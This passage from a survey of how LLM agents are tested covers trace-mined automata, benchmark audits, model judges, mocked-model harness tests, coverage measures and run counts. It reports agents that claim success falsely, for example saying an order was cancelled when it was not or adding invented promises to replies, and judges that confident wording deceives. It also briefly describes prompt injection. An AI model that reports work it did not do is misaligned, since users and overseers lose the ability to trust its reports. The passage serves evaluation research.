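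### Learning patterns from recorded runs

A company whose agent is already in use may have thousands of traces. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) turns such traces into a finite-state machine, a set of states with permitted steps between them. Each message or tool call becomes an activity, such as "call `get_order`". The machine has one state per activity plus a starting state, and it permits a step from one activity to another if the traces contain that step. The method usually drops steps that occurred only once. The machines for 12 datasets had between 7 and 43 states and took milliseconds to build.

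A program can replay a new run through the machine and compute how much of it the machine accepts. This score predicted failure no better than chance. Two likely reasons are that the machine had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones, and that it keeps track of only the latest activity. Suppose the shop's machine learned only from correct runs. In some, a customer asked about an order and the agent began with `get_order`. In others, the agent verified the customer, looked up the order and cancelled it. The machine then permits `get_order` as the first step and `cancel_order` after `get_order`, so it accepts run 4, although the agent always verified the customer before cancelling in the recorded runs.

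A classifier that also used details such as how often a run visits each state did much better. On one dataset it reached a score of 0.94, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it learned from runs already labelled as successes or failures, so it depends on another check to supply those labels.

A machine with a longer memory would reject run 4, but it couldn't solve the problem in general. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that examples of permitted sequences, however many, are not generally enough to identify the rule behind them. A sequence may be missing from the traces because it is forbidden and the agent avoided it, or because the situation never came up.

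*Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Sharma, Mittal and Hu, 2026) derives the expected behaviour from 2 to 10 runs that somebody has confirmed as correct. A program merges these runs into a graph and treats a step as essential if every path to the end passes through it. In the paper's example, an agent opens a code editor and searches for text. A loading screen appears in only some runs, so it is optional. A new run passes if it contains the essential steps in order and ends in the right state.

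After learning from three runs, the program classified the other 25 correctly, but 11 of the 14 failures came from a single artificial bug, a missing extension. Three examples are also too few to show which steps are optional. If correct agents in the shop look up the order 90 percent of the time, the probability that all three examples include the lookup is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$. The method would then fail a correct run that skipped the lookup.

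### How a habitual fault becomes normal

A program that learns expected behaviour from recorded runs learns what an agent usually does, so if the agent usually breaks a rule, the program will treat the violation as normal. For example, tau2-bench forbids an agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. In tests with the cooperative user, Quan and colleagues found that agents did this in 69.3 percent of runs on DeepSeek and 32.2 percent on Qwen. They left the rule out of their counts because it would have added the same violation to every method. AgentPex found the violation in 128 of 140 Claude traces. A program that treated rare behaviour as suspicious would accept these 128 traces and might flag the 12 in which the agent followed the rule.

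Researchers had met this problem in ordinary software long before. *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications* (2017) warns that a few incorrect examples can make a learning program accept faulty behaviour as correct. It proposes giving each behaviour a probability instead of labelling it correct or incorrect. This helps with rare faults but not with faults that occur in most runs. *Adversarial Specification Mining* (2021) points out that learning programs also assume the traces they learn from are representative, and so miss behaviour that is possible but uncommon. A test could then wrongly fail a correct but unusual run.

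Learning only from successful runs helps if the check that labelled them was good enough. Many of the tau-bench successes that Cao and colleagues re-examined contained violations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, found more in tau2-bench. They trained a finite-state machine to recognise runs that were heading for failure, then combined it with five rules for the retail agent that they had written themselves after inspecting failed runs. One rule was that the agent may cancel only a pending order. The combination revealed violations in 21 of 265 runs that the benchmark had passed. The researchers confirmed each violation in the original trace, so applying the rules directly to the traces, without the machine, should have found the same 21 runs.

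Learned patterns can still help a tester decide what to test. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a map of an agent's behaviour by talking to it, then replay a conversation up to a chosen point, such as an identity check, and change what the user does next. On four agents from tau3-bench, the tests reached an average of 38.8 to 46.0 different boundaries per agent, 2 to 7 more than tests that weren't aimed at points on the map. A separate model judges whether the agent behaved correctly, but it sees only the conversation, so it could not detect that the cancellation reported in run 3 never happened.

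## How often the checks are wrong and what model judges add

A check can give wrong verdicts even when the team that wrote it knows exactly what the agent should do. Measuring how often this happens requires people to read the traces and compare their verdicts with the check's. Vaghasiya and colleagues did this for four benchmarks. BFCL v4 and the retail tasks of tau2-bench mostly use code to decide whether a run passes. LiveMCPBench and MCP-Atlas, which offer agents large collections of tools from many servers, use model judges.

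### 92 disagreements in 496 runs

Three experts read the traces of 496 runs, each of a different task, and decided whether the agent had done what the user asked. They disagreed with the benchmark on 92 runs (18.5 percent).

| Benchmark | What decides the verdict | Runs | Disagreements | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench Retail | database comparison and assertions | 112 | 11 | 9.8 |
| MCP-Atlas | model judge that looks for expected claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5 |
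| BFCL v4 | comparison of calls and state | 200 | 40 | 20.0 |
| LiveMCPBench | model judge that reads the trace and the answer | 95 | 29 | 30.5 |

The audit separates false failures from false passes only for tau2-bench, which had eight false failures and three false passes.

These rates depend on the agents as well as the benchmarks, because a check that rejects a valid route gives a wrong verdict only when an agent takes that route. Kimi-K2.6 did the tau2-bench tasks and MiniMax-M2.7 did the rest. The experts may also have made mistakes, since Gurram's study showed that human verdicts on traces are not a gold standard. Their review took 89 hours, or 10.8 minutes per run, so if all three read every trace, each spent less than four minutes per trace on average. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed with one another.

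### Wrong verdicts from code

BFCL's errors came largely from comparing states too strictly. In 50 multi-turn tasks that the audit examined closely, the benchmark marked 25 runs as failures, 20 of them because the final state didn't match. Some of these agents had left out a required action. Others failed because of punctuation, because of a field unrelated to the request, or because the benchmark ended the run before the agent could correct an earlier step. The paper doesn't report how many of the 20 fall into each group.

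The audit also lists insistence on one route as a cause of wrong verdicts, but gives no example. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives one from a simulated refund desk. A rule that required the exact order of calls in the scripted correct runs passed all of those runs. When a real model handled 60 requests, the same rule failed 27 of the 47 runs that an ordinary rule checker had passed. In 10 of the 27, the model made all the required calls in order and only repeated some. In the other 17, it transferred the customer to a human without checking eligibility for a refund. Its instructions asked for that check, so the rule was arguably right to fail those runs.

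In one tau2-bench run, the reference answer was wrong. A customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The database and all five expected tool calls were right, but the run failed a substring check because the reply didn't contain `1628`, a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. The audit lists this case under retail, although it concerns an airline.

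In the audit's example of a reward that doesn't match the task, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database was supposed to stay unchanged. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a false pass. They may be right, but the task's author may have wanted the agent to refuse, since the expected state contains no return. The paper doesn't discuss whether the shop's policy allowed the returns.

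### What a model judge does

A model judge is a language model that receives a prompt about a run and writes a verdict. Mohammadi's prompt contains the refund desk's procedure in eight rules, a list of failure types, and the trace, which gives the agent's reasoning, the call and the result on separate lines for each step. The judge must go through the steps in order and reply in a fixed format, with its reasoning first, then the verdict, the number of the first wrong step, the type of failure and the judge's confidence.

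Model judges are useful for questions that code can't answer from the data. A program can't tell whether a refusal is polite, or whether it would make clear to Dana why the shop can't cancel a shipped order. A program also has trouble telling whether a customer has consented, as Concordat's search for "yes" showed, whereas a judge can read the customer's whole sentence.

A model judge also makes the verdict less stable, especially if a model writes the criteria too. In LiveMCPBench, one model call turns each task's text into a list of key points, and another decides whether the trace and the answer satisfy them. The benchmark includes steps written by people but uses them only if the call that writes the key points fails. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same setup 23 times on the same 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent, with a mean of 69.4 and a standard deviation of 5.4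 points.

If each of the 95 tasks had a 69.4 percent chance of passing, independently in every run, chance alone would have given the benchmark's total a standard deviation of about 4.7 points. The actual total varied about that much, although one would expect it to vary less, because an agent should pass easy tasks every time and fail hard ones every time. Not all of this variation came from the judge, because the agent also ran again each time. The auditors would have had to score the same traces repeatedly to separate the judge's variation from the agent's.

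### What the judge has to see

Mohammadi measured how much a judge depends on the evidence it gets. The test set has 100 correct scripted runs and 300 faulty ones. Mohammadi made each faulty run by changing one step of a correct run and replaying the calls. Qwen2.5-14B judged the runs with two prompts. One contained only the request and the final reply, and the other contained every step and an instruction to check each one. The table shows the percentage of runs that each method flagged as faulty, with 50 runs for each type of fault.

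| Runs | Rule checker | Judge, reply only | Judge, every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the refund policy | 0 | 34 | 100 |
| Requested the policy for an invented product | 100 | 34 | 100 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | 100 | 74 | 100 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | 100 | 76 | 100 |
| Stopped before acting | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Added an invented promise to the reply | 0 | 50 | 18 |
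| Correct runs | 0 | 33 | 0 |

The reply-only judge seems to catch at least a third of every type of fault. However, the faults in the first four rows leave the reply unchanged, so the judge received exactly the same text for a faulty run as for the correct run behind it. It flagged these faults only because it also flags many correct runs. Mohammadi therefore reports paired discrimination,

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{faulty run}) - \Pr(\text{flagged} \mid \text{its correct original}).$$

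For those four faults, $\Delta$ is 0 for the reply-only judge and 1 for the judge that saw every step. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones.

The invented promises are the most troubling result because none of the checker's rules examines the reply, so only the judge can catch them. Some replies ended with a claim that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the trace. The judge that was given every step caught all eight replies with an invented voucher, but only one of the 42 with other inventions. Asking it about the reply instead of the steps raised $\Delta$ only from 0.18 to 0.26. A majority vote of three verdicts tripled the cost and didn't help, because the judge mostly made the same mistake each time.

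The judge also did worse on real faults than on planted ones. When the same model worked as the agent, the rule checker found 13 failures in 60 runs, and the judge flagged only six of them. In the other seven, the agent had only looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved.

Larger models do better, but they still make many mistakes. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces as correct, neutral or wrong, then gave 20 models the same task. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched 81.6 percent of the labels, while pairs of human annotators had agreed on 89.1 percent. It identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in only 65.8 percent of traces. The researchers analysed the errors of two models and found that both labelled too many steps correct, which would produce false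 passes in a test.

### Wrong arguments

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used the same method on agents that read medical records and place orders. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 correct runs and put one fault in each copy. Many of the faults were wrong arguments, such as another patient's number, a dose ten times too high or too low, a dose in milligrams instead of milliequivalents, or a valid code for the wrong drug. The table gives the averages for six open-weight judges, all told to examine each step.

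| What the judge saw | $\Delta$, final answer unchanged | $\Delta$, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54 |
| The same, plus tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39 |
| The same, plus tool results | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7 |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6 |

Showing judges the tool results made the biggest difference. A judge can't tell that a dose is wrong without the laboratory value it should be based on. Showing judges the agent's reasoning didn't help, and it made them worse at noticing misreported values, perhaps because some of the reasoning repeated the wrong value as if it were right. MedGemma, a model trained for medicine, did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only judge to miss overdoses.

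These judges saw the whole run. Testers often cut long tool results to save tokens, which can make a judge reject correct arguments. *Judges Follow the Reference* describes an agent that used the correct vehicle number from a car rental search as an argument. The judges' prompt included only the first 1,000 characters of the search result, which did not contain the number, and all four judges rejected it. Across seven judges, the acceptance rate for correct values was 56 to 81 percentage points lower when their source was missing from the prompt than when the prompt contained the values.

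When the researchers cut the right value and left a wrong one in view, all four tested judges scored the wrong value higher more often than not. The paper's remedy is to have another model read the full history, without seeing the agent's value, and write down what the value should be. This nearly eliminated the errors on that test. But when the researchers replaced the value in this note with a wrong one, many of the judges' verdicts changed with it. So the judge is mostly comparing the agent's value with a stated answer, which code can do with less compute whenever the answer has a fixed form.

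A reference doesn't always help a judge. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges' scores for sequences of tool calls with a program's scores. For one set of requests of medium difficulty, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with the program was 92.1 percent without a reference, 86.4 percent with one, and also 86.4 percent with the reference for a different task. The researchers conclude that the judge relied too heavily on the reference. But a judge that followed a reference for the wrong task should have agreed much less with the program, so Gemini may instead have become stricter whenever it saw any reference. The program checks the names of arguments but not their values, so these figures don't show whether the judges would notice a wrong order number.

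### Confident false reports

Run 3, in which the agent reports a cancellation that never happened, is an especially hard case for judges. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found 616 runs, out of 9,876 from tau2-bench, in which the agent claimed success but the benchmark recorded a failure. Advani tested how well five judge models, none newer than 2025, could tell such runs from real successes using five different prompts.

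Advani measured the results by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best combination of judge and prompt reached 0.64. Giving that judge the benchmark's description of the task didn't improve the result. Advani attributes the low scores to judges treating confident wording as evidence of success, since they rated runs with wording such as "successfully" as more complete whether or not the runs had succeeded.

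A classifier that counts words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When each method could flag 10 percent of the runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge caught 13 percent. But the classifier needs labelled runs from the same kind of business, and half the runs it flagged were fine. It is better suited to choosing traces for a person to read than to deciding whether a test passes.

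These figures may make the judges look worse than they are, because Advani relied on tau2-bench's verdicts. Vaghasiya and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the retail runs they audited were false failures. If the same share of Advani's retail runs were false failures, they would make up almost a third of the recorded retail failures, and a judge would have been right to accept them. Advani used different agents, so the real share could be much lower.

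### Code first, then a judge

Because code and model judges have different weaknesses, a test can use code to check everything that has a definite answer and a judge to score only the rest. The judge can fail a run that passed the code's checks, but it can't pass a run that failed them. AgenTest divides its assertions between code and a judge in a similar way.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle, called Tool-Veritas. After each turn, code tests a set of conditions, which they call gates, on the state $s$ of a simulated environment:

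$$C_{\text{state}} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\,[g_j(s) = 1]$$

Each factor is 1 if gate $g_j$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, so one failed gate makes the product 0. A judge scores qualities such as the clarity of the reply only if the product is 1. If a tool call fails, the agent may read the error and try again a limited number of times, and the benchmark records such repairs separately.

In the shop, code would check the database and whether verification came before cancellation. Runs 3 and 4 would fail there, however convincing their messages sound. For runs 1 and 2, the judge would see Dana's request, the tool results and the reply, and decide first whether the reply tells Dana that the shop has cancelled the order, and second whether it claims anything the results don't support. "The kettle won't be coming" should pass the first check, though a list of expected phrases might miss it. Mohammadi's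 invented promises suggest that the judge is less reliable on the second, so the team should test it on a few replies with planted falsehoods before relying on it.

Six models each attempted the 70 tasks in Tool-Veritas, for a total of 420 runs. The benchmark's verdicts agreed with those of experts in 401 runs, or 95.5 percent, compared with 81.5 percent for the four audited benchmarks together. Tool-Veritas failed all 55 runs that the experts rejected, as well as 19 that they accepted.

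These results come from the benchmark's developers, two of whom work for the company CoreThink AI. They also wrote the tasks, and tasks written to suit a method of checking are easier to check. Vaghasiya and colleagues warn that the comparison with the other benchmarks isn't controlled. The experts accepted 365 of the 420 runs, so a check that passed everything would have agreed with them 86.9 percent of the time. Tool-Veritas agreed with them 95.5 percent of the time, but 19 of the 74 failures it reported, about one in four, were false.

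The results also depend almost entirely on the code checks. Of the 420 runs, 348 passed the gates and 346 passed the whole test, so the judge can have changed at most two verdicts. The experiment supports checking state with code, but it hardly tests whether a judge can be trusted with the remaining questions.

Ghafouri's study gives some independent support for combining model judges with rule checkers. The medical benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Judges together with a rule checker that could read the full medical record caught 97 percent of all planted faults. But Ghafouri had used a rule checker to select the correct runs, so this result can't show how often the combination would fail correct runs in everyday use.

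Since the judge can't overturn a failure, a wrong reference answer such as the $1,628 would keep failing good runs until a person corrected it. A team can still run the judge on failed runs, without letting it change the result, and have someone read the traces where its verdict differs from the code's. Harness Lab, the software that Vaghasiya and colleagues used for their audit, stores human verdicts separately from the official ones, so a team can correct a faulty check without losing its original verdict.

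## Testing the surrounding code with fixed model responses, and measuring coverage

The checks described so far rely on runs of a real model, which take time, cost money and vary. But the harness is ordinary code, and developers can test it like any other program if they replace the model with a mock, a stand-in that returns fixed responses. If the tools also behave the same way each time, the test takes the same path on every run, and plain assertions are enough.

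### Scripted and recorded responses

The harness works the same way whether or not a model wrote the reply it receives. A developer at the shop could therefore write this test:

```python
db = fresh_database()
model = ScriptedModel([
    tool_call("verify_customer", order_id="A17",
              email="dana@example.com", postcode="4107"),
    tool_call("cancel_order", order_id="A17"),
    message("I have cancelled order A17."),
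])
run_agent(model, shop_tools(db), "Please cancel order A17.")

assert db["orders"]["A17"]["status"] == "cancelled"
assert '"verified": true' in model.requests[1]
assert len(model.requests) == 3
```

`ScriptedModel` returns the three responses in order and keeps a copy of every prompt it receives. The first assertion checks that the harness executed the cancellation, the second that it passed the verification result back to the model, and the third that it stopped after a message without a tool call.

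The developer can also script responses that real models seldom produce. One could contain both a tool call and a final answer, which made Gurram's harness end the run without executing the call. Another could name a tool that doesn't exist. For bug reports, Chen and colleagues recommend that the developer keep the response that triggered the failure, such as a message that breaks the expected format. The developer can then replay it to test a repair, without waiting for the model to produce the same response again.

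Scripts are also useful for testing rules that code enforces. If the shop built its verification rule into `cancel_order`, a script with the two calls from run 4 would test the refusal every time. A model that follows the rule might never attempt the cancellation, so tests with a real model could fail to run the refusal code.

A developer can record model responses during a real run and replay them in tests instead of writing them by hand. Recordings preserve details of the provider's format that people forget when they write the responses themselves, but they go out of date. If a tool created order A52 during the recording and creates A53 in the test, the replayed response still refers to A52.

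### The method used at BMW and AWS

Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how teams at BMW and Amazon Web Services (AWS) combine mocks with traces. Their method has three parts:

1. **Record the run.** The harness logs each model call, tool call and memory access with OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for recording what software does. Each entry, called a span, has a name, a start and end time, and details of the action. The spans between a user's message and the agent's reply form one trace, so a conversation consists of several traces with the same conversation identifier.
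2. **Mock the model.** A stand-in offers the same interface as Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models. The developer gives it a queue of messages and tool calls, and can also insert a "real response", at which point the real model answers.
3. **Add assertions.** A class called `Expect` finds tool calls in the traces and compares their arguments or results with the expected ones. The tests run automatically before each release, and a failed assertion stops the release.

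One test uses an agent that helps drivers. In the scripted part, the agent greets the driver, asks permission to diagnose the car, calls two tools, and reports that everything is fine. The driver then asks for winter tires next Monday, and the real model takes over. The test requires the model to call tools that check the vehicle's status, list the available appointments, and book appointment IX94.

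The first assertion shows only that the harness executed the call and got the right result, because the script requested the vehicle's status. The real model made the booking call, so the assertion about the booking tests the model and could fail on some runs and not others. The test also requires the exact reason "install winter tires", which can cause false failures, as with any free-text argument.

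The team kept the real model and mocked the tools for a second agent, which helps engineers find the cause of cloud outages. Creating a cloud account with a particular fault takes time, so the test returns scripted tool results showing, for example, that somebody has removed a network access rule. The developers check whether the agent identifies that cause. Another test requires the agent to look up the system's architecture before it reads any logs, because many cloud services produce similar error messages.

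Kohl and colleagues test in layers, starting with each component alone, then the components together with a mocked model, and finally the whole agent. A layer runs only if the previous one passed, which avoids paying for model calls when a tool is broken. LangChain also recommends separate unit tests with in-memory stand-ins, integration tests with real network calls, and evaluations of the agent's steps.

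The evidence for the method's benefits is thin. Kohl and colleagues report that their developers wrote tests quickly and found the causes of failures faster, but they did not compare these developers with teams that worked without such tests.

### Changes that a fixed response hides

A mock returns its next response whatever the prompt contains. If somebody deleted "verify the customer before any cancellation" from the shop's instructions, a real model might start cancelling orders for strangers, but the scripted test above would still pass. A new model or a reworded tool description could also change the agent's behaviour without making the test fail. Kohl and colleagues give changed prompts and model updates as reasons to rerun tests, but only tests that call the real model can show how the agent's behaviour changed.

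For this reason, Red Hat recommends testing the agent's behaviour without a mock and sums up the problem as "The code works, the agent doesn't." A team can run its scripted tests after every change to the code, and add runs with the real model whenever it changes the model or anything the model reads.

### What coverage means for an agent

Coverage measures how much of a system the tests have used. Line coverage is the share of code lines that ran during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of outcomes that occurred out of all those possible at the code's decision points, so fully covering an `if` statement requires one test in which its condition is true and one in which it is false. For the driver agent, Kohl and colleagues report combined coverage of 96 percent across 136 statements and 20 branches.

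Both measures apply to the harness. They reveal little about the model's decisions, such as whether to verify Dana, because no line of code makes those. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines five other measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Tools | tools called in at least one run, divided by tools available |
| Argument boundaries | extreme values tried, such as the smallest and largest amount, divided by all those identified |
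| Paths | different sequences of actions observed, divided by the estimated number of possible ones |
| States | $1 - e^{-s/\lambda}$, where $s$ is the number of different simplified states reached and $\lambda$ the number expected |
| Models | models tested, divided by models the agent is meant to support |

The score for state coverage always stays below 1, because nobody knows how many states an agent could reach. A test suite that reaches exactly the expected number of states scores only 0.63.

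The number of possible paths is also unknown, but a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed can estimate it. If the tests produced $d$ different paths, of which $f_1$ occurred once and $f_2$ twice, the estimated total is

$$d + \frac{f_1^2}{2 f_2}.$$

Suppose the shop runs Dana's request 20 times. The agent makes the calls of run 1 twelve times and those of run 2 four times, skips the lookup twice, and takes two other paths once each. Then $d = 5$, $f_1 = 2$ and $f_2 = 1$, so the estimate is $5 + 4/2 = 7$ paths and the coverage is $5/7 \approx 0.71$. The formula fails for the original four runs because no path occurred exactly twice, which makes $f_2$ zero. Repeating Dana's request would probably raise the coverage, but it would not test how the agent handles a customer who gives the wrong postcode.

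Tool coverage is even easier to satisfy. Run 1 calls all three of the shop's tools, so a suite with that single run has a tool coverage of $3/3 = 1$. None of the five measures counts the rules that a suite has tested, but a tester can list the situations that a rule distinguishes, much as AgenTest does when it splits rules into cases. The shop's rule has at least three:

- The customer's details match, and the agent may cancel.
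- The details don't match, and the agent must not cancel.
- The customer refuses to give any details, and the agent must not cancel.

Run 1 covers only the first of the three cases, so its rule coverage is $1/3$. The shop wrote the rule for the other two. Checking for rules that hold only because their conditions never arose wouldn't reveal this gap, because the agent did cancel an order. The tester needs two more simulated customers, one who gives the wrong postcode and one who won't give a postcode at all.

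For teams of agents, *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) draws a graph of agents and tools and measures how much of it the tests exercise, with separate counts for agents, permitted tool use, forbidden tool use and delegation. If the shop forbids its front-desk agent to call `cancel_order`, ordinary requests may never test that restriction. A developer could accidentally remove it without any end-to-end test failing.

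### Which tests developers write

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 open-source agent projects with at least 100 stars on GitHub. They looked for four overlapping kinds of test:

| Kind of test | Projects | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 | 87.3 |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5 |
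| Evaluations, benchmarks or adversarial tests | 78 | 49.7 |
| Prompt-injection or other adversarial tests | 8 | 5.1 |

Prompt injection is an attack in which a web page or file contains instructions meant for the agent. Some of the security tests resemble the checks on tool calls described earlier. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests that check whether it blocks forbidden websites. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has evaluations that check whether it picks the expected tools, and recorded responses that its developers can replay.

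The study records only whether a project has such tests, not how good they are, so a project with one conventional test counts the same as one with thousands. Its categories also don't separate tests that compare wording from tests that check actions, so the study can't show how common text comparison is.

Companies with agents in use rely heavily on people to evaluate them. *Measuring Agents in Production*, based on 20 case studies and a survey of 86 practitioners, reports that 74 percent depend primarily on human evaluation and that 68 percent of the agents take at most ten steps before a human intervenes. Runs that short are practical to test with scripted model responses.

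### How much of ten harnesses the tests cover

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, measured how thoroughly developers test the harnesses of ten widely used open-source agents. They concentrated on the code that depends on what the model returns. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harness statements and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of statements that call a model, this code is

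$$\{h \in \mathcal{H} \mid \text{some } s \in \mathcal{S} \text{ influences } h\}.$$

A statement counts if it uses a value derived from the model's output, or if such a value determines whether it runs. In the shop, this would include the code that reads the arguments of a tool call and picks the function to run, but not the code that loads the settings. A program found these statements by tracing model outputs through the code. The statements made up 22 percent of lines on average, but 32 percent of branches, because much of this code tests conditions.

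Line coverage shows only that a test ran the code, and a test can run faulty code without failing. Xiong and colleagues therefore also used mutation testing, in which a program adds small faults to the code and reruns the tests. A test "kills" a fault if it passes on the original code and fails on the altered code. The table gives the results for the model-dependent code, in percent.

| Agent | Lines covered | Branches covered | Faults killed |
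|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 92.8 | 83.1 | 70.9 |
| Roo Code | 68.1 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| OpenClaw | 56.7 | 50.6 | 53.2 |
| OpenHands | 54.9 | 53.4 | 41.7 |
| Aider | 53.9 | 48.9 | 35.1 |
| SWE-agent | 44.8 | 44.2 | 24.1 |
| Browser Use | 28.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 |
| PR-Agent | 27.1 | 25.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT Researcher | 10.7 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| RD-Agent | 5.4 | 6.7 | 3.6 |

On average, the existing tests covered 44.27 percent of the lines and detected 33.60 percent of the faults. About 38 percent of the faults were in code that no test ran. About 26 percent were in code that tests ran without detecting the fault, so higher coverage alone would not have been enough to catch every fault.

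Xiong and colleagues conclude that developers pay limited attention to model-dependent code in particular, but their figures only partly support this. Line coverage was lower in that code than in the projects as a whole (44 versus 49 percent), but branch coverage was higher (41 versus 37 percent). The projects seem to have too few tests throughout.

In a sample of 700 decisions in the model-dependent code, the tests had tried every outcome for 38 percent of those that handle tool calls, 18 percent of those that handle error recovery, and 14 percent of those that coordinate the agent's work. A developer can easily write valid examples of tool calls because they have a declared format, but testing error recovery requires recreating everything that led up to the error.

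All ten projects use mocks heavily, which Xiong and colleagues say agrees with *Tangent*, another 2026 study of how developers test agents. A mocked response must be accepted by every component it passes through, or the run stops before it reaches the code under test. Kimi Code's developers wrote reusable helpers that build valid responses, imitate whole sequences of model output, and simulate the provider's server, while OpenClaw's tests build their mocks case by case. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in coverage between the two projects, but two projects are weak evidence, and OpenClaw's coverage was still above average.

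### Generating tests for a harness

HarnessTester, which Xiong and colleagues built to write such tests automatically, offers a better way to check this explanation. It finds model-dependent code that no test has run and uses a language model, GPT-5 mini, to write a test that reaches it. HarnessTester instructs the model to follow the harness's contracts, meaning the data formats, earlier steps and call order that its components rely on. The model can also request the definition of any class or function it needs to imitate.

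After two hours per project, the generated tests had raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 25.8 percentage points. Without the information about contracts, the gain was about half as large, which suggests that creating valid mocks is a large part of the difficulty.

HarnessTester's tests missed most bugs despite their higher coverage. The researchers collected 250 bugs that developers had already fixed and told HarnessTester which functions contained them. Its tests detected 43 (17 percent), compared with 15 without the contract information and 2 for the existing test generators the researchers tried. Seven more tests failed on the old code and passed on the repaired code for the wrong reasons. One left a required field out of a tool call and expected the harness to handle the omission, although nothing in the harness guaranteed that it would. A mock that breaks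 the real format can therefore cause a false failure.

Xiong and colleagues then ran HarnessTester on recent versions of the agents, with 100 functions from each codebase. It found 122 bugs, 88 of them previously unknown, for about $82 in model costs. Eleven of the 88 were in Roo Code, whose repository no longer accepted reports. Developers confirmed 69 of the remaining 77. The $82 doesn't include the time of the researchers, who inspected every failed test by hand. They don't report how many of these failures were false alarms.

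One of the new bugs was in Browser Use, which saves a history of the agent's actions and is supposed to remove passwords and other secrets first. The code removed secrets from text, dictionaries and simple lists, but skipped lists inside other lists. The generated test built an action with a made-up access token in a table of rows, saved the history and found the token still in the file. A check on the agent's calls or its reply would have passed this run, because the agent had done nothing wrong.

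Many agents also share code through frameworks such as LangChain, LlamaIndex and CrewAI, so one bug in a framework can affect every agent built on it. Long, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *LOGICHUNTER*, found 40 unknown bugs in these three frameworks, 30 of which developers confirmed. Many faults in such code produce a well-formed but wrong result instead of a crash, so their tool generates valid but unusual inputs and assertions about the intended result. A second agent reads the documentation and source code and runs small experiments to decide whether a suspicious result is a bug. About 91 percent of the bugs the tool reported were real, compared with 29 percent for the best method that couldn't investigate this way.

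## How many runs a verdict needs and what they cost

A check can grade every run correctly and still leave a team unsure whether its agent has got worse, because the next run may go differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks graded by unit tests. In one task, the agent had to add a method to a class called Paginator. Two runs at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens. Then the agent set out to "search for the Paginator class" in one run and to "check the Django source code" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put the method in the wrong place. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the task. The unit tests graded both runs correctly, but a developer who saw only one could have concluded either that the agent can do the task or that it can't.

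The researchers ran 12 setups ten times each on all 500 tasks. The share of tasks a setup solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. A new version that scores three points higher in a single run may therefore be no better than the old one.

### The pass rate and its interval

The pass rate $p$ is the probability that a run of the same agent on the same task passes the check. A tester can only estimate it, by doing $n$ runs and dividing the number of passes by $n$. This gives the observed rate $\hat{p}$. A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated in such a way that, over many repeated experiments, about 95 percent of the ranges contain the true rate. For pass rates, Wilson's formula works well even with few runs:

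$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Passes | 95 percent interval for the pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 21 to 100% |
| 18 of 20 | 70 to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79 to 96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83 to 94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85 to 93% |

An agent that fails most of the time can still pass a single run. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

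*AgentAssay*, the framework behind the coverage measures in the previous section, uses this interval to give one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above a chosen threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the verdict is "inconclusive". With a threshold of 85 percent, 45 passes out of 50 and 90 out of 100 are both inconclusive, while 180 out of 200 is just enough to pass.

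### Passing every time

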